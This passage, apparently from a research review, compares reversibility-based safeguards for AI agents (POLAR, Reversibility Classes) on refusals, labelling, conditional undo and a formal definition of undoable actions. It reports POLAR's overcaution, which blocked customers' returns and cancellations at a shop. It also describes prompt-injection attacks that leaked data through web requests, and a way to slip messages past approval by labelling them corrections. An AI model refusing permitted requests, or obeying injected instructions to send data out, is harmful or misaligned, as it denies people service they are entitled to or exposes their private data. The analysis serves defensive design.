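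Kang and colleagues, who designed POLAR, take the opposite view of outgoing messages. POLAR looks for a sequence of steps that would reverse the agent's next action, gives the sequence the lowest score of any of its steps, and blocks the action if that score is below 0.80. Partial compensation can earn a high score, but the instructions for classifying tools assign 0 to any delivery, outbound message or hand-off to a human. Kang and colleagues argue that later reasoning cannot repair an irreversible mistake once it has reached the outside world, so the system should refuse whenever it finds no way to reverse the action.

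They tested six fairly small language models as customer service agents for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company, with another language model playing the customers. Average task reward rose in only eight of the eighteen combinations of model and company. Four of the six models gained between 0.11 and 0.18 at the airline, on a scale from 0 to 1, but five did worse at the shop.

The shop's results show a problem with treating every external effect as a danger. POLAR blocked 1,745 actions, 833 of them because of an external side effect. At the shop, these were mainly returns, exchanges and cancellations, which customers often ask for. A customer who wants to return a pair of shoes is affected by the return but doesn't want it undone. Kang and colleagues suggest that refusing such requests may explain the lower rewards.

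The gains at the airline may have little to do with reversibility. One variant of POLAR accepted only exact inverses. The airline's tools have none, so this variant blocked nearly every change. It raised the reward by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full system in the same round of tests. Kang and colleagues conclude that they cannot show a benefit beyond refusing more often. They also stress that task reward doesn't measure how much harm the system prevented.

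Waghmare and Sufi agree with Kang and colleagues about sent messages, but their Reversibility Classes lead to a request for permission instead of a score. Each class comes with a suggested rule for the agent.

| Class | When it applies | Suggested rule |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing changes outside the agent | Act |
| R1, restorable | The agent can restore a recorded earlier state, and no outsider saw the change | Act, then notify |
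| R2, compensable | A known further action leads to an accepted state at a limited cost | Ask, or stay within an approved budget |
| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs a human, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask each time |
| R4, irreversible | Disclosure, or a loss that nobody can restore or compensate | Never act without authorization |

A company that reliably saves the earlier version of a file can move changes to that file into a lower class. It can't do this for a disclosure, because a backup of the supplier's data doesn't change what customers have read.

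The three groups disagree about email less than they seem to. Zhai and colleagues classify an email by what the agent can do for its user after sending it, while the other two groups classify it by what can go wrong if nobody checks it first. A supplier could reasonably require approval before its agent sends a notice and also expect the agent to send a correction if the notice was wrong.

Strict rules on outbound messages also hold up corrections, because a correction is itself an outbound message. POLAR's rules would block the supplier's retraction for the same reason they would block the notice, and the Reversibility Classes would require a person to approve it. If the agent finds its mistake at night, customers may read the notice while the correction waits for approval. A designer could exempt corrections, but then an agent could get any message past the safeguard by presenting it as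 a correction. One compromise that might work is to let the agent send a single fixed text, such as "Please disregard our last email; we will explain tomorrow".

### How reliable the labels are

With help from AI, Waghmare and Sufi drafted labels for 536 tools that agents can use through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard. To check the labels, Sufi reviewed a sample of 150 tools and rated 148, mostly by approving batches of ratings that an AI model had proposed. The ratings matched the draft labels for 75 tools, were higher for 67 and were lower for six.

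Labels changed most in the restorable class. Of the 31 tools with the draft label R1, only one kept it. Fifteen moved to R2, ten to R3 and five to R4. The reasons included different assumptions about whether outsiders might see a tool's effects, who could reverse them, and whether to allow for possible failures.

The result suggests that "restorable" is hard to apply consistently, even for people who know the definition well. For a given tool, whether an outsider might see a change depends on how each company has set the tool up. The result doesn't show that half of the labels are wrong, because the reviewer was one of the system's two designers, had seen the AI's suggestions and worked alone, and some of the suggestions contained errors.

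The standard's own labels let a tool's maker indicate, for example, that the tool only reads data or that it may destroy something, but not that an action is compensable. When Waghmare and Sufi translated these labels into their classes, the results differed from their draft labels for 118 of the 481 tools they could compare.

### When undoing erases someone else's work

The most useful of Waghmare and Sufi's experiments for a world with other people in it concern what happens if a colleague makes changes before the agent undoes its own. They prepared four versions of a text file and had the agent edit each one. In some cases a second writer then edited another paragraph or the same line. They compared three ways of undoing the agent's edit:

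| Later edit by a colleague | Restore the whole saved file | Restore only if nothing has changed since | Merge the versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Restores the file | Restores the file | Restores the file |
| In another paragraph | Erases the colleague's edit | Leaves the file alone | Removes only the agent's edit |
| On the same line | Erases the colleague's edit | Leaves the file alone | Leaves the file alone |

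All four versions of the file gave the same result in each case. Restoring the whole file erased the colleague's work in all eight cases where the colleague had edited it. Merging kept the colleague's edit in all eight, but in the four with overlapping edits it also left the agent's mistake in place for a person to fix.

The same problem appeared in Git, a program that records successive versions of a project as "commits". The usual way to undo the latest commit is to step back by one. If a colleague had added a commit after the agent's, this removed the colleague's commit and left the agent's in place. The undo can also be incomplete when nobody else is involved. If the agent made its commit while merging two lines of work, the command restored the files but not the markers showing that a merge was in progress.

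In the clearest case, the agent created a database table, a colleague added a row to it, and the agent then undid its action by deleting the table. This restored the database exactly to its original state but also deleted the colleague's row.

By the reachability formula, this is a perfect result. Comparing the database with what it would contain if the agent had done nothing doesn't help either, because the colleague would have had no table to add a row to. The row exists only because of the agent's mistake, but it is still the colleague's work. Similarly, customer C ordered replacement parts after reading the notice. The order is a consequence of the mistake, but C may since have planned a week's production around it.

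Waghmare and Sufi's remedy is a conditional undo. When the agent changed a value in the database, they saved the old value and restored it only if the agent's value was still there. This preserved later changes to other rows. If a colleague had changed the same row, the undo did nothing. The supplier's agent could use the same check before reopening an account. If A has since asked the sales team to close the account for good, the agent should leave it marked as closing.

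The few clear cases in these tests are enough to establish that restoring an earlier state can destroy later work, but not how often it does. Waghmare and Sufi picked the cases to test particular claims, and their writers always took turns, so nobody made a change while the agent was checking. They also deliberately excluded outside observers. Recovery can also depend on small technical details. For example, an unsaved draft in a closed browser tab could be recovered in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari.

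### Messages that nobody meant to send

Under Waghmare and Sufi's rules, emailing customer A that the account is closing is R4, because the agent delivers content to an outsider on purpose. Suppose instead that the agent only marks the account as closing in the database, and the database automatically notifies A. A still learns of the closure, but the rules classify the action by the database change itself, so it could count as restorable.

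The distinction is hard to defend when judged by its effects on people, because the two cases are much the same for A. Whatever the agent intended, A learns that the account is closing and may start looking for another supplier. The cases are also alike under the three requirements for exact restoration, because an outsider has received the change in both.

There is, however, a practical reason not to count every notification as a disclosure. Shared calendars, documents and project tools notify somebody about almost everything. If every notification counted, most changes would be R4 and the agent would constantly ask for permission. People who receive too many requests may start approving them without reading, which would make the safeguard ineffective.

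Waghmare and Sufi leave the question open and say that the boundary needs clearer guidance. The unclear boundary probably also explains some of the disagreement in their review, since a reviewer who counts every possible notification will give higher ratings. It might be better to draw the line by whether the recipient is likely to act on the message. A notice that an account is closing would then be a disclosure however it was sent, while a message that a meeting has moved by five minutes would not. The supplier would have to judge this for each kind of notification and would sometimes be wrong.

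Even reading can reveal something to outsiders. Fetching a web page sends a request to whoever runs the site, and an attacker can trick an agent into including private data in the request. Waghmare and Sufi therefore apply a stricter rule once an agent has read data in a session, putting any action that could send data out into R4 unless the destination is on an approved list.

They applied this rule to 2,158 recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, some of which contained attacks hidden in the material the agent read. In 29 runs, they could trace a successful attack to a particular action. Under their rule, the agent would have stopped to ask for approval before that action in all 29 runs, compared with 18 under a simpler rule that requires approval before every change. All 11 additional cases depended on treating web pages as a possible leak. In 1,209 ordinary runs, the agent would have asked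 for approval 1,904 times under their rule and 1,895 times under the simpler one.

This is encouraging for so few extra requests. But the result was calculated from old recordings of a single model. Nobody received the requests, so we can't tell from it whether people would have refused the harmful actions or what the agent would have tried next.

### A definition with its conditions stated

No one measured how real people react to a message and its correction in any of these systems. Each group's definitions determine whether a sent email counts as compensable or irreversible. These definitions differ mainly in what they leave unstated: who has to be satisfied, about what, and how much of the action's effect may remain.

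The following definition puts those conditions in the open. It is a synthesis of the results above and comes from no single source. An action is undoable for stated parties, in stated respects, by a stated time and with a stated residue. The residue is whatever difference may remain. Let $D_i(T)$ be the set of stated respects in which party $i$'s situation at time $T$ differs from what it was before the action, and let $\rho_i$ be the differences that may remain. The action is undoable with probability $p$ if the agent has a policy $\pi$, based only on what it can observe, such that

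$$P_\pi\big(D_i(T) \subseteq \rho_i \ \text{ for every stated party } i\big) \ge p$$

The other definitions are special cases. Exact restoration covers every party and every respect, and allows no residue. Rectifiability allows any number of new facts as residue, but no existing facts may be lost. Compensation allows whatever residue the programmer considers acceptable. Equivalence for an observer covers only what one named party can see. Holding a message back sets the deadline for undoing before anyone receives it. The allowed residue can also include a colleague's later work, so that the agent has no reason to erase it.

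The definition needs a probability because success may depend on what other people do. If $p$ must be 1 whatever they choose, the definition becomes a form of guaranteed reachability. Otherwise, it relies on a forecast of their behaviour.

Applied to the mistaken email, the definition gives several answers, because people can mean several different things when they ask whether the agent can undo it:

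| For whom | In what respect | By when | What remains | How likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The supplier | Account records | One hour after the mistake | Entries in the log | Certain, if nobody else has changed the records |
| All three customers | Not knowing about the notice | One hour after the mistake | Nothing | 12.5%, if they read their mail independently |
| A customer who reads both emails | Expectations about supply | When the customer reads the correction | Memory of the episode and less trust | Fairly likely |
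| Three customers who ordered elsewhere | No order with another company | Before the parts ship | Memory, less trust and perhaps cancellation fees | 51%, if each independently agrees with probability 0.8 |

The standard definition gives only the answer in the first row. The second row is closest to what people usually mean by taking back an email, and the agent can't tell afterwards whether it has succeeded. A thank-you note also fails in that row, but nobody would ask to undo it in that sense.

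Under this definition, anyone can make an action count as undoable by choosing the conditions to suit. A supplier could list itself as the only party and its database as the only respect, and then truthfully declare that its agent can undo every email. The definition can't prevent this, but it makes the omission easy to spot, since a customer or regulator can read the declaration and see that customers aren't listed. It would help if someone other than the agent set the conditions before the agent acts, when nobody yet knows which conditions would excuse a mistake.

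Waghmare and Sufi similarly argue that a claim of recovery should be specific enough for a test to prove it wrong. They want it to identify the affected state, what the agent saved, what the agent is allowed to restore, and the conditions under which the method works. In their example of a pending merge in Git, a claim failed such a test and needed another condition.

The agent also needs a record of whom it has contacted and why, because it can't list the parties without one. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveys agents that keep information from one task to the next. It argues that commitments to outsiders must remain traceable to the stored information that authorized them. It classifies 435 works and finds more research on accumulating and retrieving such information than on recovering from errors in it. For the supplier, a traceable record would link each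 notice to the mistaken database entry behind it, so whoever finds the error in one customer's notice could also find the other two customers.
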